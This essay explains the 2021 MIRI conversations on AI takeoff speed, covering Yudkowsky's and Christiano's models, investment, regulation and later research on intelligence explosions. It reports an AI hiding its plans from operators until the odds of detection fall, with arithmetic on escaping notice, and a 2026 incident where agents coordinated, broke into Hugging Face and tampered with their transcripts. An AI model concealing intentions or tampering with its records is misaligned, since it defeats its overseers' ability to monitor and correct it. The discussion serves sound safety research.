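# The 2021 MIRI conversations on AI takeoff speed and what followed from them

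## Who took part, and what each side believed before September 2021

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means a machine that can do roughly all the intellectual work that people can. Nobody had built one in 2021, and the researchers who expected one disagreed about how it would arrive. Much of the disagreement was about "takeoff", which the research group AI Impacts describes as AI going from a small source of influence in the world to an overwhelming one. In his book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom called a takeoff slow if it lasts decades or centuries, moderate if it lasts months or years, and fast if it lasts minutes to days.

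In September 2021 the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that studies the dangers of AGI, opened a set of chat channels where its co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky argued with researchers from other organisations until late November. The longest argument, between Yudkowsky and Paul Christiano, was about takeoff. Yudkowsky expected AI to jump to being powerful enough to end the world, with little economic upheaval beforehand. Christiano expected AI to improve continuously, though fast by any historical standard, and to transform the economy along the way.

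### The participants

Yudkowsky had been writing about machine superintelligence for about two decades. His MIRI colleague Nate Soares, the institute's executive director, moderated the opening conversations, and Rob Bensinger, also at MIRI, edited and posted the logs, according to Bensinger's introduction to the *2021 MIRI Conversations*.

Christiano came from the part of the field that works directly with machine-learning systems. He worked at OpenAI from 2017 to 2021 and led its research on alignment (the effort to make AI systems do what people intend), according to Axios' *OpenAI adds AI safety official to its board* (2026). By the time of the chats he had left to run his own small nonprofit, the Alignment Research Center, which he had introduced that April in *Announcing the alignment research center* (2021).

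*Late 2021 MIRI Conversations*, the introduction to the logs on the Effective Altruism Forum, lists the affiliations of most of the other participants. Ajeya Cotra worked at Open Philanthropy, a large funder of AI safety research now called Coefficient Giving. Carl Shulman was at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, Rohin Shah at DeepMind, and Richard Ngo at OpenAI. Holden Karnofsky, who contributed comments, had co-founded Open Philanthropy and began leading it jointly with Alexander Berger in 2021, as he announced in *Open Philanthropy's New Co-CEO*.

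Cotra and Shulman mostly sided with Christiano on takeoff, but the three had not formed their views entirely independently. In the log *Shulman and Yudkowsky on AI progress*, Yudkowsky asked how separately they had reached their opinions, and Cotra joked that Shulman was "the source of all opinions" at Open Philanthropy. Shulman said that his views on the economy were his own and that he had worked through the evidence from brain evolution long before. He said Christiano had heard those points from him and had also come up with some of them unaided.

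### How the chats came about

The series began on 5 September with a different subject, when Ngo and Yudkowsky started debating how hard it would be to align a powerful AI. They continued on and off for more than a week. During those talks, Ngo asked Yudkowsky to respond to "Takeoff Speeds", an essay that Christiano had posted in February 2018 and that many people in AI safety treated as the standard case for a gradual takeoff. On 14 September, Yudkowsky read the essay and typed comments into the channel as he went. He started at 16:52 and was still writing more than four and a half hours later (Yudkowsky and Christiano, 2021). Christiano joined at 22:15 and began by saying that Yudkowsky's views, so far as they predicted anything about 2015 to 2020, had been "much more wrong than right". The two continued past midnight.

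The conversations took place on Discord, a chat service, and the published text stays close to what the participants typed. According to the note at the head of the first log, between Ngo and Yudkowsky, the editors fixed typos and a few confusing sentences, added links and paragraph breaks, moved some messages so that replies followed questions, and removed nothing of substance except the names of people who preferred not to appear. MIRI's index calls the transcripts "deliberately highly unedited and raw". People talk past one another, and they stop mid-argument to go to bed and resume the next day. The logs are therefore good evidence of how each person reasoned under pressure, but rather poor evidence of anyone's considered position.

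In a note he added in November, Yudkowsky asked readers not to describe any argument as his "main" one, and to report only that he gave a particular reply on a particular day. He asked this because he picks his arguments to address whatever obstacle he thinks his opponent has run into, so a different opponent would have drawn out different arguments.

Six logs deal mainly with takeoff. The dates of the talks below come from MIRI's index. The publication date of the first log comes from MIRI's blog (2021), and that of the second from GreaterWrong (2021), a mirror of the forum LessWrong. MIRI's *December 2021 Newsletter* (2021) lists the next three as already out. The publication date of the last comes from *2021 MIRI Conversations* (Barnett, 2025), a set of audio versions.

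| Log | Talks | Publication |
|---|---|---|
| Yudkowsky and Christiano discuss "Takeoff Speeds" | 14–15 September 2021 | 22 November 2021 |
| Christiano, Cotra, and Yudkowsky on AI progress | 20–21 September 2021 | 25 November 2021 |
| Shulman and Yudkowsky on AI progress | 21–22 September 2021 | by the end of December 2021 |
| More Christiano, Cotra, and Yudkowsky on AI progress | 22–24 September 2021 | by the end of December 2021 |
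| Conversation on technology forecasting and gradualism | 23 September – 2 October 2021 | by the end of December 2021 |
| Christiano and Yudkowsky on AI predictions and human intelligence | 19 October – 27 November 2021 | 23 February 2022 |

The remaining logs, on alignment, came out before, between and after these. The last appeared on 28 February 2022. The next day, MIRI announced that Yudkowsky, Soares, Christiano, Ngo and Shah had agreed to answer readers' questions on LessWrong.

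### Christiano's picture: a boom first

In his 2018 essay, Christiano proposed a definition of the vague term "slow takeoff" that could be checked against economic statistics. Takeoff is slow if world output (the total yearly production of the world economy) doubles over some complete four-year interval before it first doubles within a single year. He expected the same order at other scales, with an eight-year doubling before a two-year one, and so on.

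An economy that doubles in four years grows by about 19% a year, and one that doubles in a single year grows by 100%. An eight-year doubling requires growth of about 9% a year, and a two-year doubling about 41%. In ordinary years around 2021, the world economy grew by some 3 to 4%, a pace at which output takes between 18 and 23 years to double. Christiano's "slow" takeoff therefore requires the world economy to grow about five times as fast as usual for four years, and then to speed up again. It would probably count as moderate on Bostrom's scale.

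If AI pushed growth to 15, 20, 30 and then 50% in successive years, output would multiply by about 2.7 over the four years, and if growth then reached 100% in the fifth year, the takeoff would count as slow. If growth were instead 4, 5, 10 and 40% before the 100% year, output would have risen by only 68% over the first four years, and the takeoff would count as fast, even though everyone alive had just seen a year of unprecedented growth. The test requires a sustained boom, not just some warning, so a world could fail it and still look nothing like the one Yudkowsky described.

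Christiano expected the boom mainly because a worse version of a technology is easier to build than a good one, and so tends to come first. He argued that incredibly powerful AI would be preceded by AI that was merely very powerful, enough to give the world, say, 50% growth but not yet 100%. He thought the gap between the two would probably last years. According to MIRI's summary of the September debate, he believed that the essential technology already existed in systems such as GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, and that it only needed to be scaled up with more computing power over the coming decades.

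He therefore considers "slow" a misleading word, because a slower takeoff means larger effects sooner. His argument holds the arrival date of superintelligence fixed, at 2040 for instance. The world of 2037 then looks much like today's if takeoff is fast, but is already several years into the strangest boom in history if takeoff is slow. According to the essay, the dispute is thus about the period before superintelligence, and the other camp expects growth to leap from 3% a year to 3,000% with no period of 30% growth in between. Yudkowsky objected both to holding the date fixed and to this description of the other camp.

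### Yudkowsky's picture: business as usual, then the end

Yudkowsky expected that "growth stays at 5%/year and then everybody falls over dead in 3 seconds", with no year of 3,000% growth in between. The AI would then turn the world into paperclips, the field's stock example of a worthless goal pursued by a very capable machine. He accepted Christiano's own test, saying that if an AI consuming the solar system over a few days could count as the first one-year doubling, he would happily argue that no four-year doubling would come before it.

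The three seconds refer only to the moment of death, not to the whole process leading up to it. Earlier that month he had told Ngo that in the best case, with many social problems already solved, there might be a period of three months to two years in which only a very few groups had AGI and could choose not to scale it up to the point of disaster. He told Shulman that his view allowed for strange and powerful AI products in the final couple of years but did not require them. He expected such products to have little effect on growth figures, chiefly because he thought regulation and slow adoption would keep them out of most of the economy. According to MIRI's summary, he also thought that nobody yet knew how to build AGI and that the discovery was likely to take people by surprise.

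In late 2008, Yudkowsky had debated the economist Robin Hanson in a long series of blog posts over whether a generally intelligent AI could very quickly improve its own abilities, an event the participants nicknamed "foom". Hanson and Yudkowsky's collected volume of the debate also contains guest posts by Shulman, who was thus already involved in the argument, and the transcript of a 2011 rematch held in person. According to Scott Alexander's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, Hanson thought the AI revolution would resemble the agricultural and industrial ones, with many people improving many technologies over decades or longer. Yudkowsky then recast his side as a technical report, *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013). It starts from the statistician I. J. Good's thesis that a sufficiently advanced machine could build a smarter version of itself, which could build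 a smarter one still, and so on until the result far exceeded human intelligence. Whether that happens depends on how much additional intelligence each round of work produces, and Yudkowsky proposes that everyone in the dispute write down a curve for this return and say which historical facts would refute it. The evidence he weighs includes the evolution of human ancestors, Moore's Law (the steady growth in the number of transistors on a chip) and the progress of chess programs. When he announced the report, he singled out its argument that the growth of our ancestors' brains shows that the benefit of additional brain size was rising, presumably because the wiring was getting better. By 2021 he believed that events had gone further against Hanson than he himself had predicted. His main example was GPT-3, which had a simpler design than he had thought such general ability would need. He thought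 Hanson's arguments were reappearing in Christiano's essay.

Dividing the participants into two sides misrepresents both Christiano, who did not think of himself as defending Hanson, and Shulman. He told Yudkowsky that broadly human-level AGI would mean an intelligence explosion in less than a year, which resembles Yudkowsky's own view. But Shulman thought AI would produce a great deal of economic value beforehand, through systems that were worse than people at general reasoning but partly compensated with vastly more experience.

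### Why the speed mattered to them

The two camps shared premises that most economists and many AI researchers in 2021 would have found extraordinary. Both expected AI to transform the world at least as thoroughly as industrialisation had, and to speed up the making of better AI. Both also thought that a powerful system with the wrong goals could be a catastrophe for everyone. Christiano had just founded an organisation to work on that problem, and in the chats he spoke of "doom" and "the end times" as readily as Yudkowsky did. They disagreed about what the last period before the danger would look like, when people could still do something about it.

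The most obvious thing at stake was how much warning people would get. If AI visibly upends the economy for several years, governments and the public may come to treat its dangers as imminent. The Global Priorities Project, a research group in Oxford, had argued that support for safety work might then match or exceed support for work on climate change, and that researchers might do hundreds of times as much safety work as in all previous years combined. A slower takeoff would also let them do more of that work in sequence, with each result building on the last. Yudkowsky expected hardly any of this to happen in time, so if anyone prevented the disaster, it would be more or less the people already working on safety.

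A continuous path also gives people practice. Weaker systems can deceive their operators or pursue the wrong goal while the damage is still repairable, and engineers can study these failures before they build anything stronger. Such systems might even do much of the safety research themselves, which Ngo gave as one reason he was less pessimistic than Yudkowsky. Yudkowsky answered that people would have to get certain dangerous things right on the first try, when a single mistake would be fatal, and do it before easier and more reckless technologies had spread.

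Takeoff speed also affects who ends up with power. In a sudden takeoff, the first group to build AGI may gain a decisive strategic advantage, meaning a lead so large that nobody can resist it. In a gradual one, the Global Priorities Project noted, developers would probably license their systems widely and competitors would have time to catch up, so several powers would coexist. Coexistence may be safer in the gradual takeoff Christiano expected, but Yudkowsky considered it dangerous because once many groups had AGI, one of them would sooner or later run it at full strength. What little hope he had lay in the short period when only a few groups had AGI, and in one of them using it to stop everybody else.

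The expected speed of takeoff affects what people should work on before AGI arrives. Christiano pictured plans for AGI playing out in a world where everything was already going crazy, while his opponents pictured something close to the world of 2018 with one project about to pull ahead. *How do takeoff speeds affect the probability of bad outcomes*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, points out that if the world changes a great deal before superhuman AI arrives, as Christiano expected, present work on policies and institutions may be irrelevant by then, which is a reason to favour foundational research and training people who can adapt.

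Yudkowsky doubted that even a clear warning would do much good. Christiano had supposed in his essay that everyone would probably be "freaking out" by the time AI was incredibly powerful. Yudkowsky replied that the world was in some sense freaking out about Covid too, yet the American drug regulator still moved slowly, and rich countries did not rush to build more vaccine factories once they had most of their own doses. At several points in *Yudkowsky and Christiano*, he granted for the sake of argument that early AI might make somebody a fortune or even double the economy, but each time he added that everyone would still die.

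## What "continuous" means: the critique of 14 September 2021 and the replies

Christiano argued that a slightly worse AI would come before an incredibly intelligent one. This predicts a boom only if a second claim is also true, that the slightly worse AI would transform the world almost as much, with economic growth and military power nearly as great. Yudkowsky would accept the first claim if it was read loosely enough, but he called the second "massively invalid". He argued that a precursor may contain 95% of a system's technology without having even 10% of its effect. Chimpanzees, for example, have nearly all of the human brain's design but have not got a tenth of the way to the Moon, and no cryptocurrency appeared a year before Bitcoin with 95% of its ideas and a tenth of its transactions.

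Yudkowsky also thought the word "continuous" committed people to too little. Some part of the development process is always continuous, so whatever happens, somebody will be able to look back and find earlier systems that foreshadowed the last one. A prediction of continuity therefore has almost no content until its author specifies what should change smoothly. Yudkowsky's comments that evening contain at least four candidates: the AI's design, its measured capability, its effect on the world, and its own incentives.

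### Design, capability, effect and incentives

Designs nearly always change gradually, since engineers reuse most of what they have. If a final system rests on 20 insights, there will usually have been an earlier one with 19. But the last insight may account for most of the performance, so capability can jump even when the design changes only slightly. Yudkowsky's example was an AI system that doesn't work at all until somebody tells its builders about batch normalisation, a trick for stabilising the training of neural networks. Christiano agreed that this happens all the time to individual projects, but denied that it happens at the frontier, where people have already found the easy improvements. He thought that whether people see a jump depends on when they build the first version of a technology. If they build it while it is still nearly useless, as he thought OpenAI had just done with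 its programming model Codex, later versions improve from a low base without a dramatic jump.

The effect on the world can jump even when capability doesn't. Yudkowsky imagined an AI that designs nanoscale factories not quite good enough to do anything decisive (his stock example of a decisive skill is making two strawberries identical cell by cell). Its operators keep quiet, because they know that showing it off would bring unwelcome attention without saving the world. Outsiders notice nothing until the factories are good enough. He made a similar point about the attacks of 11 September 2001, noting that no newspaper had carried a tenth of that story a year earlier, in type a tenth of the size.

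Later that night Yudkowsky asked whether Christiano's view ruled out a world-ending prototype with no commercially successful precursor containing 90% of its technology. Christiano said he had no strong view about how much technology the earlier systems would share. He claimed that earlier systems could already do practically the same thing as the world-ending system. He was therefore defending continuity of capability, and examples of shared design do not bear on that claim. Examples in which capability grows smoothly but its effect is delayed are harder to reconcile with his view, because his own test for a slow takeoff is based on world output.

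The argument about incentives is the most specific to AI. Yudkowsky wrote that before there is an AI that can act while hiding everything from its programmers, there will be one that can hide 95% of what its actions mean, perhaps only two hours earlier. The earlier AI does nothing because it does not want to get caught, and the later one strikes. A small gain in concealment could matter this much because the chance of being noticed compounds over many steps. If a plan takes 100 steps and the operators have an independent 95% chance of overlooking each one, the whole plan escapes notice 0.6% of the time. At 99% per step the chance is 37%, and at 99.9% it is 90%. The odds rise steeply but continuously, while the AI's behaviour can change suddenly, because an AI that waits for good odds gives no sign of its intentions until it has them. Its operators may even mistake its restraint for good character.

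Yudkowsky's scenario requires an AI that knows how well it can hide and is patient enough to wait. A 2026 incident suggests that some AI systems will act without either quality. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter et al., 2026) describes how roughly 1,200 OpenAI agents, each meant to work alone on a cybersecurity test, coordinated over a makeshift message board, broke into the AI company Hugging Face and tried to tamper with their own transcripts. People found out, which gave them the kind of warning that the scenario rules out. But agents on a cybersecurity test are weak evidence of how an AI with a long-term plan would behave, and an AI that was still waiting would not appear in any incident report.

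### The nuclear pile

Christiano's essay applies the same reasoning to recursive self-improvement, the feedback loop behind a foom. He wrote that AI will be mediocre at self-improvement before it is great at it. Yudkowsky answered that even the simplest models of feedback are not so reassuring, and gave nuclear fission as his example.

In a nuclear pile, a neutron splits an atom, which releases more neutrons, some of which split further atoms. The multiplication factor is the average number of neutrons that each neutron produces in the next generation. Suppose a pile starts with a million neutrons. At a factor of 0.999, about 45 remain after 10,000 generations, and the reaction is dying out. If the builders raise the factor by 0.2%, to 1.001, the population instead grows to about 22 billion over the same number of generations.

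Yudkowsky then said that humans took about 10,000 years to go from mediocre at improving their own mental tools to barely able to build AI, a very short time in evolution. Scaling that down, he expected AI to be mediocre at self-improvement about a month, or possibly an hour, before it was great at it. He accused Christiano of tacitly assuming that "before" means five years before, not five days.

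The pile shows that a smooth input can produce a very unsmooth output. It doesn't show how long AI would spend near the threshold, because that depends on how quickly the factor rises and how long a generation lasts. Suppose the factor rises by 0.001 a year. After it passes 1, the population grows 22,000-fold in about seven hours if a generation lasts a millisecond, but in about 41 years if a generation lasts a month. In Chicago in 1942, as Yudkowsky noted, an almost critical pile existed an hour before the critical one. An AI that improves itself by editing its own code in seconds might resemble that pile, but one that has to spend months training a successor would not, unless its factor shot up far above 1.

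A pile below the threshold also stays active as long as an outside source supplies neutrons. If the source adds S neutrons per generation, the population settles at S/(1 − k), where k is the multiplication factor. That is 2S at a factor of 0.5, 10S at 0.9 and 1,000S at 0.999. Human researchers are such a source for AI. If each improvement they make leads AI to make half an improvement more, which leads to another quarter, and so on, AI ends up contributing as much as the humans do, although the process would still die out without them. Research would then speed up visibly long before it could sustain itself, unless the factor jumped from nearly zero to above 1. Christiano and Yudkowsky's disagreement was more or less about whether such a jump would happen.

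### The crossover point

Christiano's own model starts from the moment when AI contributes as much to AI progress as human researchers do. He expected AI's usefulness to double about once a year around that time, not once every few weeks. If human researchers contribute a constant amount of progress each year and AI's contribution doubles annually, then three years before the crossover AI adds 12.5% to what humans achieve. It adds 25% the next year, then 50%, and then 100% at the crossover. A year later the total is three times the human rate. Progress doesn't jump, but the curve bends upwards quite sharply around the crossover, as Christiano said it would, because AI's fast-growing contribution is overtaking the constant human one.

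After the crossover, AI's own progress increasingly makes AI better at producing progress. Christiano expected successive doublings of AI output to take about a year each until AI took over, and then six months, three months and so on. If every doubling takes half as long as the one before, the time from the crossover onwards is

1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + 1/16 + … = 1 year.

All the doublings, however many there are, fit inside that year. After the first ten, output has grown 1,024-fold and less than nine hours of the year remain. The twentieth takes thirty seconds. No real process would follow the formula to its end, but by this arithmetic Christiano's continuous takeoff finishes in something anyone would call a foom. In one respect it is more violent than the nuclear pile, because its doubling time keeps shrinking, while the pile's stays fixed as long as its multiplication factor does.

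Christiano denied that AI would already be improving very fast when it overtook humans. He asked why this would happen when its capability was doubling every ten seconds, and not earlier, when it was doubling every year. He thought human culture had overtaken biological evolution when the two were equally fast. Yudkowsky demanded to know when in prehistory human intelligence had been exactly as fast as evolution. Nobody can give a date, but Christiano's argument requires only that the two speeds crossed while both were still modest. Whether they did depends on how human intelligence arose, and the two men interpret that history very differently.

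Yudkowsky also asked whether it would count if AI sped up every part of research except the journal editors. Christiano replied that he meant the field's overall output, whatever the bottlenecks, and that if human gatekeepers held that output down permanently, AI would never reach the crossover and he would have been wrong. He also conceded that a hard takeoff would be very likely if people refused to use AI for AI research, or were unable to, for reasons unrelated to its abilities, and then one day became willing. The smoothness of his model therefore depends on people using each AI for research about as soon as it is any good at it.

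A week later, on 21 September, he described the most extreme fast takeoff he found plausible. In that scenario, AI replaces human researchers outright, although he would have expected the two to do better together. Earlier AI has also had no effect on the physical economy. He called this "kind of unlikely but at least coherent". It is close to Yudkowsky's picture, except that the year of ever-shorter doublings still has to come first.

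### Time to foom

In the same conversation, Christiano proposed restating the disagreement by asking how long any given AI system would take to foom if left to itself. He expected the answers to form a smooth graph and guessed that the time was halving each year, given the rate of progress in hardware and software. In principle even a weak system might foom eventually, but nobody was building one to do so because it would be uselessly slow.

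If the time to foom halves every year, as Christiano guessed, an AI that needs eight years is not worth starting, because one built two years later needs only two and finishes first. The AI that finishes earliest starts when the time to foom has fallen to about 1.4 years (one year divided by the natural logarithm of 2). An AI able to foom in two hours would not be possible until more than a decade after that, long after the earlier AI had finished. If the time to foom halved every month instead, the earliest finisher would need about six weeks. The steepness of the graph therefore sets the length of the takeoff, and Christiano's expectation of a year or so follows from his guess about the slope.

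Yudkowsky did not believe in the graph. Thirty yearly halvings amount to a factor of about a billion, and he did not think GPT-3 would foom even if it had a billion times as long to think as the systems of thirty years later. Christiano agreed that GPT-3 would just keep producing one web page after another. But he distinguished being smart enough to foom from wanting to, and he thought the minimum level at which it makes sense to say an AI wants to foom was probably not that hard to reach.

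Ajeya Cotra then put the disagreement in terms both men could use. For a weak enough AI, the time to foom is infinite, and at some threshold it becomes finite. She thought Yudkowsky expected it to drop from infinity to a pretty small number, while Christiano expected it to drop to a pretty large one and keep falling from there. Christiano said this was probably the main disagreement. Both already accepted that an AI able to foom in two years would come before one able to do it in two hours. They differed on whether it would clearly come more than two years before, as it would have to in order to finish first. Cotra also pointed out that Yudkowsky had sometimes allowed a couple of years for AI to go from subhuman to superhuman, if it went like the scaling-up of AlphaGo, and that a couple of years was basically what Christiano believed. She thought Yudkowsky ruled out very little, while Christiano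 ruled out the two-hour end of the range.

Later work gives Yudkowsky some support on the infinite part. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, objects that in the usual growth models, enough weak researchers can replace any strong one. This implies that some number of first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led development of OpenAI's first GPT models. In Tadepalli's alternative, AI can do only a certain share of research tasks, and adding copies doesn't help with the rest. With the figure he uses for how poorly one task substitutes for another, unlimited AI labour on half of all tasks raises total research effort to at most about six times the human level. If AI can do 90% of tasks, the limit is about 370 times.

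A weak AI might therefore never foom, no matter how long it ran. But the limit rises smoothly as AI learns more tasks, so the model produces Yudkowsky's sudden drop only if AI learns many tasks at once. Yudkowsky expected AI to do this by discovering what he called the core of generality.

### What would go on the y-axis?

The crossover and the yearly doublings both require a way to tell how fast AI is progressing. When Christiano asked on the first evening whether one could measure this, Yudkowsky said obviously not, and asked what the y-axis of such a graph would be. He had a rough feeling that things had gone faster in 2015–2017 than in 2018–2020, but could not have explained to a sceptic what had gone faster.

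Christiano offered two measures. The first is how fast the computing power needed for a fixed task is falling. He later cited a halving time of a little over a year for ImageNet, a standard test of image recognition. The second is how the quality of the output, or even the revenue, changes when resources are held fixed. Yudkowsky thought these would be cool to measure but doubted that they had much to do with anything important.

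Researchers have since done considerable work using measures of the first kind, but it has not fully resolved his doubt. Chan and colleagues admit that it is unclear how to weigh doing old tasks more cheaply against doing new ones. The Oxford philosopher Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, illustrates the problem with chess. Programs have improved roughly linearly in Elo rating points, but Elo is a logarithmic scale, so the same progress is exponential when measured by the odds of beating a fixed opponent. Whether AI progress is "accelerating" can likewise depend on the choice of scale.

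Some conclusions, however, still hold when the scale changes. Ord shows that if two measures can grow without limit only together, then either both reach infinity at a finite date or neither does. Christiano's shrinking series is a claim of this kind. Yudkowsky's objection therefore weakens the claim of steady yearly doublings before the crossover more than the claim of a runaway after it.

### Do the doublings really shrink?

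Christiano had assumed that each doubling would take half as long as the last. The actual ratio depends on two effects. Better AI supplies more research labour, which shortens the next doubling, but researchers make the easy discoveries first, which lengthens it. Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, argued that the first effect could outweigh the second once AI automates AI research.

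The returns to research effort are usually summarized by a number called r, which is how many times software quality doubles when cumulative research doubles. Under full automation, progress accelerates if r is above 1 and slows down if it is below 1. Ho and Whitfill estimate r at between 1.2 and 1.9 for three subfields of AI. Chan and colleagues calculate that, at the average of these estimates, each doubling of software quality would take about 76% as long as the one before. If the first doubling took 4.5 months, which is roughly how long software improvements now take to double the efficiency of training, nine doublings would take about 17 months. Progress would by then be more than ten times as fast as at the start.

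| Assumption | First four doublings, in months | Sum of the endless series |
|---|---|---|
| Christiano's guess, after the crossover | 6, 3, 1.5, 0.75 | 12 months |
| Central case of Chan and colleagues | 4.5, 3.4, 2.6, 2.0 | about 19 months |
| Returns below 1, with each doubling 10% longer | 4.5, 5.0, 5.4, 6.0 | no limit |

The middle row has the shape Christiano described, though it is less steep. The bottom row is also possible, since the 90% ranges for two of the three subfields extend below 1, in one case down to 0.38. The estimates also come from years when computing power was growing quickly, so some of the apparent improvement in software may have come from more hardware. Chan and colleagues add that if testing new ideas takes ever larger experiments as models grow, software alone could not produce an explosion. Most estimates also err in the other direction by leaving out improvements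 made after a model's initial training.

Tadepalli splits the returns into capability, the widening range of research tasks that AI can do, and efficiency, the work it gets from each unit of computing power. He requires both to exceed 1, and his central estimates are 3.45 for capability and 1.07 for efficiency. A self-sustaining explosion occurs in 49% of his simulations. It occurs in none of the fifth with the slowest efficiency progress and in 85% of the fifth with the fastest. The simulations hold hardware and human labour fixed and leave out the computing power needed for training and experiments.

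Yudkowsky's analogy seems to fit in one respect, since a small difference in a badly measured number can determine whether the process runs away or fizzles out. But takeoff would be abrupt only if returns were well above the threshold of 1. If discoveries get harder at the rate Chan and colleagues assume, returns of 1.07 would make each doubling only about 5% shorter than the last, and the endless series of doublings would take around eight years. Forethought's *How Quick and Big Would a Software Intelligence Explosion Be?* gives about a 60% chance that a software explosion would compress more than three years of AI progress, at recent rates, into less than one year, and about a 20% chance that it would compress more than ten years of progress into that time.

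The later terms of Christiano's series face a more physical obstacle, because somebody or something has to complete each round of improvement. Ord distinguishes the doubling time from the generation time, which is the time it takes to get from one AI to its improved successor. If the generation time cannot fall below some minimum, growth may still be faster than exponential, but it cannot reach infinity at a finite date, because only finitely many rounds fit in and each adds a finite amount. Ord gives an early example that avoids this problem. In 1985 the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff imagined AI researchers who double the speed of the computers they run on. The faster computers shorten the generation time, so successive doublings take two years, one year, half a year and so on, adding up to four years.

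Training runs for the largest models can take three months or more, according to Chan and colleagues. In Christiano's schedule, doublings are shorter than that from the third one on. AI may make training faster, and some loops are already very short, since an AI can take just seconds to rewrite the software around a fixed model. Ord expects such loops to run out of gains quickly if nothing else improves. He finds it plausible that growth would climb from human speed to a much higher but steady machine speed, and later level off. If so, neither Christiano's thirty-second doubling nor Yudkowsky's foom within hours would happen by this route, unless each round brought an enormous gain.

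Continuous progress can still be very fast. Ord points out that a steady tenfold speed-up would deliver a decade of progress every year. In *Davidson on Takeoff Speeds*, Scott Alexander observes that the face of Mount Everest is continuous too, but nobody would want to ski down it. He was discussing Tom Davidson's model, in which AI goes from being able to do 20% of human jobs, weighted by economic value, to all of them in about three years, and becomes significantly superhuman within another year.

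Yudkowsky's prediction of a month has held up less well than his analogy. By September 2026 AI systems were writing most of the code at the companies that build them, yet Chan and colleagues judged that the gains had not reached the threshold for an explosion, though newer systems were probably approaching it. By then AI had been a mediocre contributor to its own improvement for well over a month. Yudkowsky could reply that he meant a program that rewrites itself, not one that helps human engineers, and that the month has not yet begun.

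## Would AI transform the economy before it became dangerous? The dispute over regulation and deployment lags

Christiano's model of takeoff is smooth only if people put each AI to use soon after it becomes useful. He expected them to, because doing so would be profitable. In "Takeoff Speeds" he supposed that somebody could raise a certain sum to train an AI able to take over the world. He argued that six months earlier, it would almost certainly have been worthwhile for somebody to raise half that sum to train an AI that could merely transform the world, because its owner would collect six months of absurd profits. He reasoned similarly about military advantage, since a rival who had spent less, but earlier, could have used the lead to take the latecomer's possessions. If the reasoning holds at every earlier step, many cheaper and mostly profitable projects would come before one that could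 end the world.

In his conversation with Yudkowsky on 14 September 2021, Christiano roughly estimated research and development spending at $100 billion a year for computer hardware and $10 billion for AI, and guessed that the total would reach trillions before AI became dangerous. Tech companies could raise AI revenue to a few hundred billion dollars a year by redirecting research they already paid for. After that, he expected the money to come from AI's own earnings and from investors hoping for more. Going from $110 billion to a trillion takes a little over three doublings, so spending could get there within a few years without any single increase looking unusual.

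Heavy investment matters to takeoff because it uses up the easy improvements. A small team can leap past a field that hardly anyone has worked in, but Christiano did not think it could leap past an industry with trillions of dollars of research behind it. He said his view would move towards Yudkowsky's if spending on AI research went from $100 billion in all of history to $1 trillion in a single year.

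Yudkowsky doubted that investors were so reliable. On 20 September, assets linked to Evergrande, a Chinese property developer, were falling sharply in price, although he had been reading about the firm's troubles for several weeks. Financial markets have far more participants than the chip or car industry and are much easier to enter. In Christiano, Cotra and Yudkowsky, he asked why wise investment should force AI's effect on the economy to be early and smooth if even financial markets react late and wildly. Christiano replied that the market as a whole had dropped 1.5% since Friday, after drifting down 2.5% over the previous two weeks. Yudkowsky called a move of that size noise and said he had meant the wider swings around Evergrande itself.

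The example shows that investors can overlook things, but it is weaker evidence for a sudden leap. A price can fall by half in a morning because traders only need to change their minds, whereas a chip plant takes years to build. Inattentive investors could still underfund the decisive line of research until somebody stumbles on it, and then the trillions invested elsewhere in AI would give little protection.

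### An economy that turns cleverness away

The other doubtful assumption in Christiano's argument is that useful AI will be allowed to earn money. Yudkowsky said that researchers could already design a vaccine in a day and that bureaucracy caused the rest of the delay, so an AI that designed one in an hour would change almost nothing. He thought that regulation accounted for most of the cost of aeroplanes and medical technology, and that building houses was more or less illegal. Governments that cared about doubling output could open their borders and let people build. They didn't, so he saw no reason to expect them to let AIs build houses. Even flawless machine translation would leave most barriers to trade, migration and cross-border hiring in place, because few of them are linguistic.

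He summed this up by saying the world had built an economy that "rejects improvement based on small amounts of cleverness". A slightly better version of e-gold, an early digital currency, would have failed because e-gold was already illegal. Somebody had to invent Bitcoin, which could operate without regulators' approval for long enough to become enormous. By analogy, AI would have to be clever enough to get round governments before it could remake the economy. But Yudkowsky thought that any AI able to transform the economy rapidly despite bureaucratic resistance would also be able to foom, unless its makers had somehow got it to refrain. If so, there would be no intermediate AI of the kind Christiano described, strong enough to cause a boom but too weak to end the world.

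Yudkowsky's favourite example of a wasted technology was self-driving cars. A car that can handle 99% of road situations is almost worthless on ordinary streets, but it would work perfectly well in a new city with fences, gates and no other cars on the road. Such cities could yield large economic gains. He imagined a similar world, without housing limits or closed borders, where people had started building these cities five years earlier and finished in six months. He found it very plausible that output there would double before AGI had a major impact, though perhaps not within four years.

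This is a large admission, because it makes his forecast of a flat economy depend much more on how people behave than on what early AI can do. Christiano questioned the comparison. He thought GPT-3 had few uses mainly because it was still dumb, and much less because it failed to cover every case. If he was right, better models would open up markets without any new laws.

Yudkowsky also had a statistical reason to expect growth to stay on trend, since world output is the sum of more small things than almost any other number. Most products also pass through many stages before anyone buys them, so when one stage speeds up, goods pile up at the next. He expected AI to leave output roughly on its path until an AGI stopped taking part in the human economy and started its own. He said the company that ended the world might be able to build a true self-driving car with the same technology, but regulators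 would normally have approved it only a few years after everyone was dead.

He made an exception for lightly regulated fields. If he had to bet on some AI product making a sudden jump in revenue, he would choose coding tools such as Codex, or artificial companions. But he doubted that even ten times as many programmers would raise world output much, though he was less sure of that. He also pointed out that revenue is a poor measure of usefulness. If several companies sell equally good coding assistants, competition drives prices down and customers keep most of the benefit.

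### Chips and research before houses

Christiano could not see why Yudkowsky kept talking about houses and healthcare, since nobody's account of explosive growth began there. Both sectors are slow and hard to expand, and they have little effect on how fast anything else grows. He expected people to use AI mostly to improve computer hardware and software, and then to build more of what that requires, including chip plants, data centres, solar panels, power lines, robots and mining equipment. He was not much interested, for this purpose, in whether ordinary people got richer during the transition or only after it.

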